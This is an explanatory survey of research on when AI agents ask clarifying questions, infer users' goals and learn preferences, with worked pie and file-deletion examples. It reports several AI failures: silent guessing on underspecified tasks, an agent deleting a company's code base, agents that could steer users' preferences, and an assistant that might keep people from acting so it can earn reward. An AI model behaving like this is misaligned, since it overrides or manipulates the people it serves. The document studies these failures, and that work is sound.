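An agent can also state an assumption and proceed. It might write, "I took 'old' to mean unopened for a year, and moved those files to a holding folder." The user can read this in a second and correct it if they meant something else. The message helps much less if the agent has already deleted the files, or if the message is on page 30 of a report.

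Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, includes possible corrections when calculating whether to ask. They tested it on questions with several possible meanings. In one version, the conversation ended with the agent's answer, and in the other, the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, even counting the corrections. The other methods all asked more questions. They could not account for the fact that a wrong answer was now easy to fix.

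Waiting is sometimes the best option. If the user is away until tomorrow and a day's delay lowers the value of the outcome by 1, waiting and then asking is worth 9, minus the burden of the question. The agent can do other work in the meantime. But if the disk is about to fill up and crash an important service, doing nothing might be worth −50. An agent that couldn't reach anyone or move the files would then do better to delete them, even though deleting them is worth −12.

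### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file after a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also wants the model to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. These instructions cover many of the factors in the decision rule, but they leave the model to judge how much doubt or potential damage justifies a question.

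*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a guideline from an earlier version of the spec that told models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines have the lowest level of authority in OpenAI's system, so context can override them even if the user never mentions them. A model may therefore ask fewer questions if the user has dismissed the last five.

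OpenAI expects models to rely more on their own judgement when they work as agents. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. That favours reversible steps over frequent questions, which makes sense for long tasks that would otherwise stall whenever the user was away. OpenAI revised the Spec again on August 18, 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits, plus some small edits. The list doesn't mention clarifying questions.

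Anthropic puts less weight on rules in general. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it usually prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, so that its model can find the best action in situations that rules would fail to anticipate. OpenAI gives predictability as a reason for writing down defaults. A default for clarifying questions tells users what to expect, while judgement lets the model adapt, since the same question may be welcome at one time and annoying at another. Under either approach, the model still has to estimate the value of asking.

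Written rules are also a poor guide to what models do. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and its GPT-5.1 model missed nearly nine in ten of Matsnev's incomplete shopping requests.

### Needless questions, silent guesses and late questions

A question is needless if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does, if the user has already answered it, or if the answer matters less than the interruption. In Matsnev's shopping test, about three quarters of GPT-OSS-120B's requests for clarification were about tasks with complete instructions. Agents that ask to reduce their uncertainty are also prone to needless questions, since they may ask about things that don't affect the task. In the experiment on ambiguous questions, when the agent's answer ended the conversation, two such methods running on GPT-5.4-mini were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8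 times as many questions.

Silent guessing is harder to notice, because the finished work looks as though the request had been clear. One sign is an assumption that appears in the agent's reasoning or its choice of files but not in anything it tells the user. Another is high confidence on a task where the user left out something important. Raising a model's reasoning effort doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini very rarely asked for clarification when they set its reasoning effort above low. The model seemed to use the extra effort to write a better answer to the question it had assumed.

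A question comes too late if the agent has already done the thing it is asking about. An answer can't help once the agent has permanently deleted the files. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an agent from the software company Replit that wiped a company's code base during a test run. An agent may also ask about the scope of a report after writing most of it, leaving the user to accept the wrong report or have it redone. A reviewer can catch this in a log by checking whether the agent asked before the first step that depended on the answer. Agents don't need to ask everything at the start, since some steps, like making Alice's crust, don't depend on the answer.

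### The costs depend on what people care about

The decision rule requires an estimate of how bad a mistake would be, and that depends on the person. Deleting a folder of duplicate screenshots might be a loss of 5, while deleting the only photographs of someone's late father could be a loss of far more than 100. An agent that assumed a loss of 5 for the photographs would value a perfect answer at 3. If asking a question carried a penalty of 4, the agent would delete the photographs without asking, because its estimate of the loss was wrong even though its arithmetic was correct.

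Researchers have mostly supplied these numbers themselves. Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis was worth ten animals and that every question carried the same penalty. They describe measuring the real mental effort of answering as an open problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the penalty. In one experiment, messages carried no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty rose steadily after that. Their household test counts every preference equally, so serving drinks first matters as much as using non-dairy milk. Equal weighting would be a serious error if the person were allergic to milk.

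Dong and colleagues didn't have to tune a threshold for each domain, but they did have to specify the value of success in each. In an unfamiliar domain, an agent would need to work out the stakes as well as the possible goals and the prior. Some knowledge of the stakes probably carries over, such as that permanent losses tend to be worse than temporary ones and that people dislike interruptions. It is harder to know that a dull-looking spreadsheet is evidence in a lawsuit. Armstrong's argument that strong corrigibility first requires working out human values raises a similar problem on a larger scale.

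An agent can partly protect itself by treating the stakes as uncertain too. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a mistake with the files would mean a loss of 5, and a 10% chance that it would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss from a mistake is then 14.5, so acting without asking is worth 5.1 and a perfect answer would add 4.9. That justifies asking a question with a penalty of 4, whereas an agent that was certain of the lower figure would have acted without asking. But to give the higher figure even a 10% chance, the agent has to know that people sometimes keep things they can't replace in folders that look like clutter.

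## Choosing the question and learning from the answer

A common way for an agent to choose a question is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the agent gives one of two possibilities a probability of p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is 1 bit for an even split and falls to 0 as the agent becomes certain.

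Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, calculate a question's gain by subtracting one entropy from another:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the agent already knew the goal

They illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions in which the agent must identify a famous man born in the 20th century. "Is he European?" has a gain of 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, because the candidates split about evenly and most have a clear answer. "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" has a gain of 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. The agent can't predict the answer, but knowing who the man was wouldn't help it predict much better, so the answer would hardly help identify him. Choosing questions this way raised language models' success rate at the game by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting them to come up with questions themselves.

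### Why the most informative question can be the wrong one

An agent that helps someone only needs to know things that affect what it should do, unlike a player of 20 Questions, whose whole task is to identify the target.

Suppose Alice has asked for a cherry pie and her robot can ask one more question before it starts. It thinks she is equally likely to eat in the kitchen or the garden. Asking where she will eat would yield 1 bit of information, but the robot would bake the same pie either way. It also thinks there is a 25% chance that a guest avoids gluten. Asking about that would yield 0.81 bits, and the robot would make a different crust if the answer were yes.

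Suppose an ordinary pie is worth 10 if everyone can eat it and 0 if someone can't, while a gluten-free pie is worth 6 in both cases. If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is an ordinary pie, worth 7.5 on average. If it asks about gluten first, it can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. The gluten question is therefore worth 1.5, and the garden question is worth nothing.

A third question could be worth more still. If there is a 5% chance that a guest has a dangerous milk allergy, a pie made with butter might be worth −100 in that case, and a dairy-free pie 6 in any case. Taking each question on its own gives these results:

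| Question | Information gain | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen or garden? (50% each) | 1 bit | 0 |
| Does a guest avoid gluten? (25% yes) | 0.81 bits | 1.5 |
| Is a guest allergic to milk? (5% yes) | 0.29 bits | 3.8 |

Information gain ranks the three questions in exactly the wrong order. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to it because it doesn't account for how well the task goes afterwards. A designer can partly fix this by measuring the agent's uncertainty about which pie to bake instead of its uncertainty about Alice. The garden question then scores zero, as it should. But the gluten question still scores higher than the milk question, because entropy doesn't reflect that one mistake is far worse than the other.

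Researchers on recommendation systems have long used the value of information instead. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) scores a question by how good the system expects its best recommendation to be after the answer. This picks the same question as the value of information, because the value of acting without an answer is the same for every question. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out that an agent can make good or even optimal decisions without complete knowledge of what someone values, so it can leave a lot unresolved.

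Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether language-model agents find the facts that matter. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff. In each task, an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, for example that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. For each fact, a solver finds the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds, and calculates the most that plan could lose. This loss is called regret, and because it is a worst case, calculating it doesn't require probabilities.

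Some facts have a large effect on the user but don't change the best decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe is the same at either price. Other facts affect the decision only in combination. In one routing task, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides causes no regret if the agent knows only its records, but causes a regret of 0.141 (on a scale from 0 to 1) once it knows the other hidden facts. An agent that scored questions separately at the start would have no reason to ask about that limit.

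Many of the relevant facts have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan, such as a return time for vehicle 2. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better than an agent that couldn't tell the two apart. The models could usually make a workable plan when they had all the facts at the start, with first plans that were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of tasks. That rose to 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the facts, because they chose their questions poorly.

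Tang and colleagues describe this as ongoing work. Their operator answers only questions about specific objects, which makes the agents' job harder than it might be in an office. A real dispatcher who was asked "Is there anything else I should know?" might well mention the 10:00 return, but this operator won't answer the question. Real people can also be less helpful than a standard simulated user. When 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for the standard simulated user.

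### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions

A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among four options at most 2. People can easily choose from a short list, and the agent can estimate how likely each answer is, which it must do to calculate information gain or the value of information. Choudhury and colleagues have their agent ask multiple-choice questions. But a list can leave out what the person wants. If the robot offers apple, blueberry and cherry, Alice has to reject all three to get peach, whereas "What filling would you like?" lets her ask for it directly. Open questions take more effort to answer, and the replies are harder to interpret.

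Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared several ways of learning what people want in preregistered experiments with 388 participants. In their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a 2023 version of GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes, using one of three formats: open questions, yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. Other participants described their preferences in writing or, in one of the three domains, labelled real examples.

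Everyone then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from what they had told it:

- In content recommendation, participants rated 16 newspaper and magazine articles.
- In moral reasoning, they decided whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in 28 situations.
- In email validation, they decided whether 54 email addresses were well formed. This tested what people believed about email addresses more than what they wanted.

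The score was based on the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, with extra credit for reaching a good prediction early. Open questions did better than written descriptions in content recommendation and email validation, and about equally well in moral reasoning. In content recommendation they also did better than labelling real articles. But GPT-4 could also predict answers with no information about the person, and in email validation only the invented examples significantly improved on those predictions, so doing better than a written description was evidently not hard there.

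Participants generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge an example. Li and colleagues tested for significant differences between GATE and the older methods, so their study doesn't establish which type of question is best. They prompted GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer but didn't have it calculate the value of each question, so a method that chose questions more carefully might do better.

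### Turning answers and actions into evidence

To learn from an answer, the agent estimates how likely the person would have been to give that answer under each possible goal. It multiplies each likelihood by the probability it had already given that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the agent can use it to learn from the person's actions in the same way.

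The likelihoods have to come from a model of how people choose. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the chance of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action under that goal) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions

β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

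Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice wants apple, 30% cherry and 10% blueberry. Before it can ask, she takes a bag of cherries out of the freezer, which also contains apples and blueberries. Taking the right fruit is worth 1 to her, taking the wrong fruit is worth 0, and β is 2.

1. If she wants cherry, the chance that she takes the cherries is e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%. If she wants one of the others, it is 1 ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or about 11%.
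2. The robot multiplies each likelihood by the probability it started with. That gives 0.236 for cherry, 0.064 for apple and 0.011 for blueberry.
3. After rescaling, the probability of cherry is 76%, apple 21% and blueberry 3%.

The result depends heavily on β. With a β of 0.5, the robot would be only 41% sure of cherry, and with a β of 5 it would be 98% sure.

The model treats mistakes as random, so they should average out over time, but systematic mistakes don't. If Alice always grabs whichever bag is on top, and the cherries are on top for three days, a robot with a β of 2 will be more than 99% sure that she wants cherry. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated systematic mistakes mislead an agent that assumes errors are random.

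Answers in ordinary language add another difficulty, because no short formula gives the likelihood of an answer like "something fruity, but not too sweet". One option is to prompt a language model with the conversation to infer what the person wants. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed possibilities that contradicted earlier answers and became confident too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew. Their method therefore checks every possibility against every earlier answer, discards those that don't fit, and treats the rest as equally likely.

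The agent also needs a way to add goals that nobody listed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a method from Hadfield-Menell's team that replaces the assistance game's fixed θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12" and add "no dairy" after a question. A language model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation and removes those that become unlikely.

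One version of GOOD then ranks the sets by comparing them in pairs. If the model judges one set more likely than another, the first gets two winning points and the second gets two losing points. A set with 6 winning and 2 losing points has an estimated win rate of 75%. A set with 60 and 20 has the same estimated win rate, but the agent can be surer of it. The agent acts on sets with a high win rate and little uncertainty about it, and may ask more about the others.

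Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of candidate goals included the right one, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while simpler prompting methods did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, and so might miss the right one, pairwise comparison scored 33%, about the same as the other methods, which scored between 27% and 37%.

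They also tried GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of coding task. In each case, at least one of its two versions matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it. This is a fairly weak test, since only one version had to do well each time. Language models simulated the users and judged the results, although human raters ranked the methods similarly on parts of the shopping and robot tests.

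### What behaviour cannot reveal

Alice's habit of grabbing the top bag illustrates a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns her wishes into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An agent that watches her has to infer both, but many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose a robot knows exactly what Alice would do in every possible situation, and she always bakes cherry pie. It could explain this in several ways:

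- She likes cherry pie and is good at getting what she likes.
- She hates cherry pie and consistently does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wants nothing at all and acts purely out of habit.
- She values each action she takes for its own sake, whatever it leads to.

All four make the same predictions everywhere, so watching her for longer can't distinguish between them. For any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores it and produces the behaviour the robot observed. Without further assumptions, the robot therefore can't rule out a reward function under which its own plan does at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake.

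Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must produce Alice's behaviour, and the "pure habit" one contains almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest. The explanation that she hates cherry pie is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of both her wishes and her planning.

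They also argue, but cannot prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this is right, an agent that looks for the simplest explanation will prefer one that no human would accept.

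To rule out the absurd explanations, the agent needs beliefs about which wishes are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the agent can't get them from observation alone. The noisily rational model is one such assumption, though it is too strong where people are biased. Other researchers model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them along with the person's preferences. An agent could also learn how people plan from cases where it already knows what they want.

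The theorem still applies when an agent asks questions, since an answer is also behaviour. "I like cherry" is evidence about Alice's wishes only if she knows what she likes and says so honestly. That is a safe assumption about pies but a less safe one about larger questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

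People often agree when they infer what someone else wants, so they must share many of these assumptions. Language models have presumably learned some of them from what people write about one another, which would explain why the models rarely suggest that Alice hates every pie she bakes. If so, nobody listed the assumptions explicitly, which makes it hard to check whether they are right for a particular user.

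### People who have no preference yet

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that it is often unrealistic to assume, as we have so far, that the person already has a preference for the agent to find. Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a size and a budget, but if they have never heard of lugs, they can't say how deep the lugs on the sole should be. Asking them wouldn't help, even though lug depth affects which terrain is safe to walk on. Saracay and colleagues want agents to help users construct such preferences during the conversation.

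They borrow three categories of product feature from economics and match each with something the agent can do:

- For search features, such as price, people already know what they want, so a question is enough.
- For experience features, people know what they like when they see it, so the agent has to show them examples.
- For credence features, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, people need an explanation before they can form an opinion.

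To check this, they asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Participants could answer directly or request examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% requested both kinds of help. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Except for gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

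The study shows that questions alone are not always enough. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the preferences people formed, since it counted any written preference as a success, and some participants may have just repeated something from the examples.

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark called CoShop, in which simulated users shop for clothes, films and books. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the right item, so the user must have learned enough to recognise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to talk to the user. No model that had to talk to the user exceeded 56% in any of the three areas.

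GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when Saracay and colleagues let users answer any question about any feature, but 27.7% when users needed examples and explanations for some features. The agents' instructions summarised the theory of the three categories, but no model proactively explained technical features. Models also asked unnecessary questions. In about 20% of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already clearly said.

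The models showed examples but mostly described the features users already knew about. Replacing those descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%. Since this needed no change to the model, some of the problem should be easy to fix.

### When helping becomes steering

An agent that helps people form preferences can also influence which ones they form. It might explain how lug depth affects grip, or it might show only expensive boots until the user thinks boots cost that much. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent is manipulating someone if it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. This test depends on the person already having preferences, so it is much less useful for someone who had no view about lugs until the agent brought them up.

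CoShop can't settle the matter either, because every simulated user has a target item, the last one that a real person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. The target's features are fixed, though the user doesn't know all of them at first. An agent that talked the user into something else would fail the test. A real shopper has no hidden target and may be just as satisfied after being talked into a different boot.

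The model behind GOOD has a related weakness. In an ordinary assistance game, θ is fixed, so the agent can't gain by changing what the person wants. In the version by Ma and colleagues, the reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies, and the goals can change during the conversation. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would have a reason to encourage the person to adopt many easy goals. GOOD doesn't plan this way, but an agent trained on that reward could learn to.

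There is a little evidence about whether questions shift people's preferences in practice. Li and colleagues compared participants who had talked to GPT-4 with those who had only written a description. For most test cases, similar shares of the two groups answered yes, so GPT-4 apparently didn't push people in a common direction. Individuals could still have moved in opposite directions without changing the group averages, and GPT-4 wasn't being used to sell anything.

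A developer could test whether an agent steers users' preferences by showing similar users different but equally fair sets of examples. If their preferences mostly follow whichever set they saw, the agent is largely choosing for them. Some influence is unavoidable because any set of examples leaves something out. It is easier to defend if the agent gives accurate reasons, includes options less convenient for it or its developer, and tells the user how it chose the examples. How dangerous such influence could be from a more capable agent is one question in the argument about catastrophic risk.

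### One user's preferences and the skill of learning anyone's

An agent may be able to apply what it has learned about someone's preferences to new tasks. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) present a method for this, CLIPR, in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*. A language model looks through example tasks, finds choices that depend on taste, and asks about those the user hasn't yet settled. It then writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and consults them whenever it has to choose.

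CLIPR asks for more information if its accuracy drops unusually far below its past average. It accepts a new rule only if the change wouldn't have made its earlier decisions worse. This protects it against a single misleading answer, but the user has to say after every decision whether it was right. The method also assumes that preferences stay the same.

In a study of 30 people, Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE, which keeps the whole conversation instead of writing rules, and CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections. On 14 kitchen tasks similar to the examples, CLIPR chose the preferred option 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On 41 less familiar tasks, some of which had nothing to do with kitchens, the figures were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%. CLIPR's lead over GATE on those tasks was not statistically significant, so a record of the conversation may carry over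 about as well as a list of rules.

In tests with simulated users, many rules that one language model had written also worked for others, and sometimes a model did better with another model's rules than with its own. Someone who changes assistants therefore wouldn't have to answer the same questions again.

But in these tests, the agent carries over only information about one person. The unfamiliar tasks involved the same seven kinds of preference as the kitchen tasks, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food. "Always serve drinks cold" helps at a picnic with the same user, but it could be wrong for the next user, or even for the same user when they have a sore throat.

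An agent that is helpful across domains would also have to help users it doesn't know. CLIPR partly does this by looking for unsettled preferences, but its designer must supply example tasks in which those preferences make a difference.

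## Training an agent with simulated partners

In the methods described so far, an agent calculates what to ask, using probabilities and values that a designer or a language model supplies. A designer can instead let the agent practise with a partner whose goal it can't see, and reward it when the two of them achieve that goal. The agent earns more reward if it finds out the goal, so training can teach it to look for information even if nobody programs it to ask questions. Training can take millions of games, so a program usually has to take the person's place.

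### A question that nobody programmed

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together: a principal, which plays the user, and an assistant. At the start of each game, only the principal is told which of two kinds of object to collect. In most of the experiments, they move around a five-by-five grid for ten steps. Both score +1 when either of them picks up an object of the right kind and −1 for the wrong kind. They can't send messages, and the assistant gets no rewards until the game is over, so it has to work out the target from how the principal moves.

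The pair scored 4.6 on average. A principal trained to play alone scored 4.0, and a pair in which the assistant also knew the target scored 4.9. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the assistant had no memory of earlier steps.

The assistant's behaviour depended on whether the principal's moves were penalised and how far the players could see. When each move by the principal lost the pair 0.4 points, the principal mostly stayed put and the assistant earned 3.2 of their 3.6 points. In some games, the assistant inferred the target from the principal's not having moved. When both players could see only one square around them, the assistant followed the principal until the principal did something that revealed the target, then left to collect objects by itself.

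Something close to a question appeared in a tiny L-shaped world with one object. In half the games the assistant could see whether the object was worth collecting, but the principal couldn't tell which games these were. Each move by the principal lost the pair 0.1 points. When the assistant didn't know about the object, the two networks learned to do this:

1. The assistant moves to where the principal can see it.
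2. The principal moves until it can see the object.
3. If the object is good, the principal takes one more step towards it. If not, it stays where it is.
4. The assistant collects the object or leaves it alone.

Training would reward this because an answer raises the pair's average score. Suppose the object is equally likely to be good or bad, and the principal needs one step to look at it. Without an answer, collecting the object and leaving it are both worth 0 on average. With an answer, the pair gets 0.8 if the object is good and −0.1 if it is bad, or 0.35 on average. The principal could volunteer the answer every time, but it would waste its moves whenever the assistant already knew. Both networks learn by trial and error, which favours moves that lead to higher scores, without calculating these averages.

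The environment had only eight possible tasks, and the networks had trained on all of them. The signal also depended on timing. An assistant that had already learned the object was bad sometimes moved into view late in the game, and the principal didn't respond. The pair had apparently learned a private code, which no human tried to use.

Ten people took part in a separate experiment about collecting lemons or plums, in which the assistant saw the world as images. Each person played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a statistically significant improvement. The assistants scored 4.6 with the principals they had trained with.

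Woodward and colleagues traced this gap to the 12% of games in which the assistant always collected the wrong fruit. Without those games, people and assistants averaged 4.7, so the assistants could work alongside people once they knew the goal. This comparison slightly favors the games with people, because the 4.6 from games with the training partner still includes any in which the assistant misread that partner. Even so, it suggests that the assistants had learned to interpret one particular partner's movements and sometimes misread people, who moved differently.

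### Ten to the four hundredth power houses

*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley, studies an assistance game with about 10^400 possible goals, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten block types, counting air. The person and the assistant can both move, place blocks and break them. The pair scores +1 for each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 for each that takes it further away.

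The assistant's network estimates how likely each block type is at each position, which takes only 11,000 numbers, because no agent could keep a separate probability for each of 10^400 possible houses. These estimates can't represent a belief such as "the roof is either all brick or all wood", but they are enough to score a single action, since each action changes at most one block.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that learns directly from rewards, but the assistant built nothing useful. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. The reward signal was also noisy, because even a good guess can lose points and the score depends partly on what the other player does. If the assistant is 70% sure of a block, placing it gains 0.4 points on average but still loses a point three times out of ten.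 After several adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, it built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might gain by keeping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. This search requires knowing each move's result and value. In Minecraft, both depend on the goal house, which the assistant can't see. A neural network therefore uses everything both players have done to predict which assistant actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each position, and what the person will do next.

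The search uses these predictions as follows:

1. It picks an assistant action, favouring those that look promising, have scored well so far or haven't had much attention.
2. It draws a likely human action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the new state of the building and estimates the reward, averaging over the blocks that might belong there.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined. The network estimates the future reward from there, and the search uses that to update the value of every action on the way.

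After 100 such passes, the assistant tends to choose the action that the search tried most often. In training, the network learns to predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's actual moves and the true blueprint. The assistant's beliefs about the house can also change during a search, because an imagined human action is evidence about the goal. The assistant can therefore plan for what it might learn, like the robot that left Alice's crust empty until she came home.

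AssistanceZero built 27% of the structure when it helped a simulated builder with houses it had not trained on, and it reduced the number of blocks the builder placed or broke from 200 to 158. It did equally well with the search switched off after training, so the network had learned from the search during training.

Some of what the assistant learned looks a lot like ordinary help. When someone outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out, which requires little knowledge of the rest of the house. In another case, it had built the walls one block too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it began breaking the others. The assistant can't ask questions in words, but it could place a block it is unsure about and see whether the person breaks it. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test whether it ever places blocks for that purpose, so the evidence that it *seeks* information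 is weaker than in the L-shaped world.

### The simulated builder

Training the agent requires a simulated builder that acts like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of such a builder, using recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. This table compares three of the models with real people building alone. Prediction error is the model's cross-entropy on people's moves, and lower is better.

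| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO model, which approximates the noisily rational model, predicted people's moves worst of the eight models and built much too fast. The imitation model predicted moves well, but its small errors accumulated until it fell behind. piKL searches for moves that make progress and favours those a person is likely to make. It predicted moves well and built at a realistic pace.

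Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. All these tests were simulated. Real people used only an assistant trained with piKL, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of model matters to them.

### Comparison with imitation, and a test with people

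Many language-model assistants first learn to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant in two similar stages. They generated 10,000 building sessions with an imitation model, removed the blueprints and trained a network to predict the builder's moves. They then fine-tuned the network on recordings of the experienced human helper, trying 540 combinations of settings.

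With the piKL builder, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 241. AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced them to 179. However, fine-tuning had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise for about eight million steps, so more recordings might have helped the fine-tuned assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't include a comparison with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply because raters can't easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

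Sixteen people took part in the human study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant and with an expert human. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announces a version that keeps training on each player's own games, but gives no results.

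### Conventions, single worlds and general skills

An assistant that scores well with its training partner may have learned a convention that only the two of them share, a skill that works only in one world, or something more general. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to distinguish these possibilities. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. If an agent trains with a copy of itself, the pair might settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", while another pair might settle on the reverse. A player from one pair will then fail with a player from the other.

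Training with a varied population of partners can teach an agent to go up if the other player goes down. In Jha and colleagues' tests, agents trained this way coped better with new partners but failed when the squares moved slightly. Agents that trained with copies of themselves on many random grids handled both new partners and moved squares. With unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, they scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. A rule like "red goes up" is useless when the squares keep moving, so the agents probably had to learn rules that other agents would also find.

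Training in varied environments doesn't always prepare an agent for new partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a game where both players have to reach the same one of two squares. Agents trained with copies of themselves on many grids still formed conventions. With new partners on new grids, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. To get those partners, Zhang and colleagues trained a population of agents on random grids and kept early, half-trained versions alongside the finished ones, so that the final agent also met clumsy players. They also trained the final agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Removing that prediction made the agent worse at working with unfamiliar partners in the cooking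 game Overcooked.

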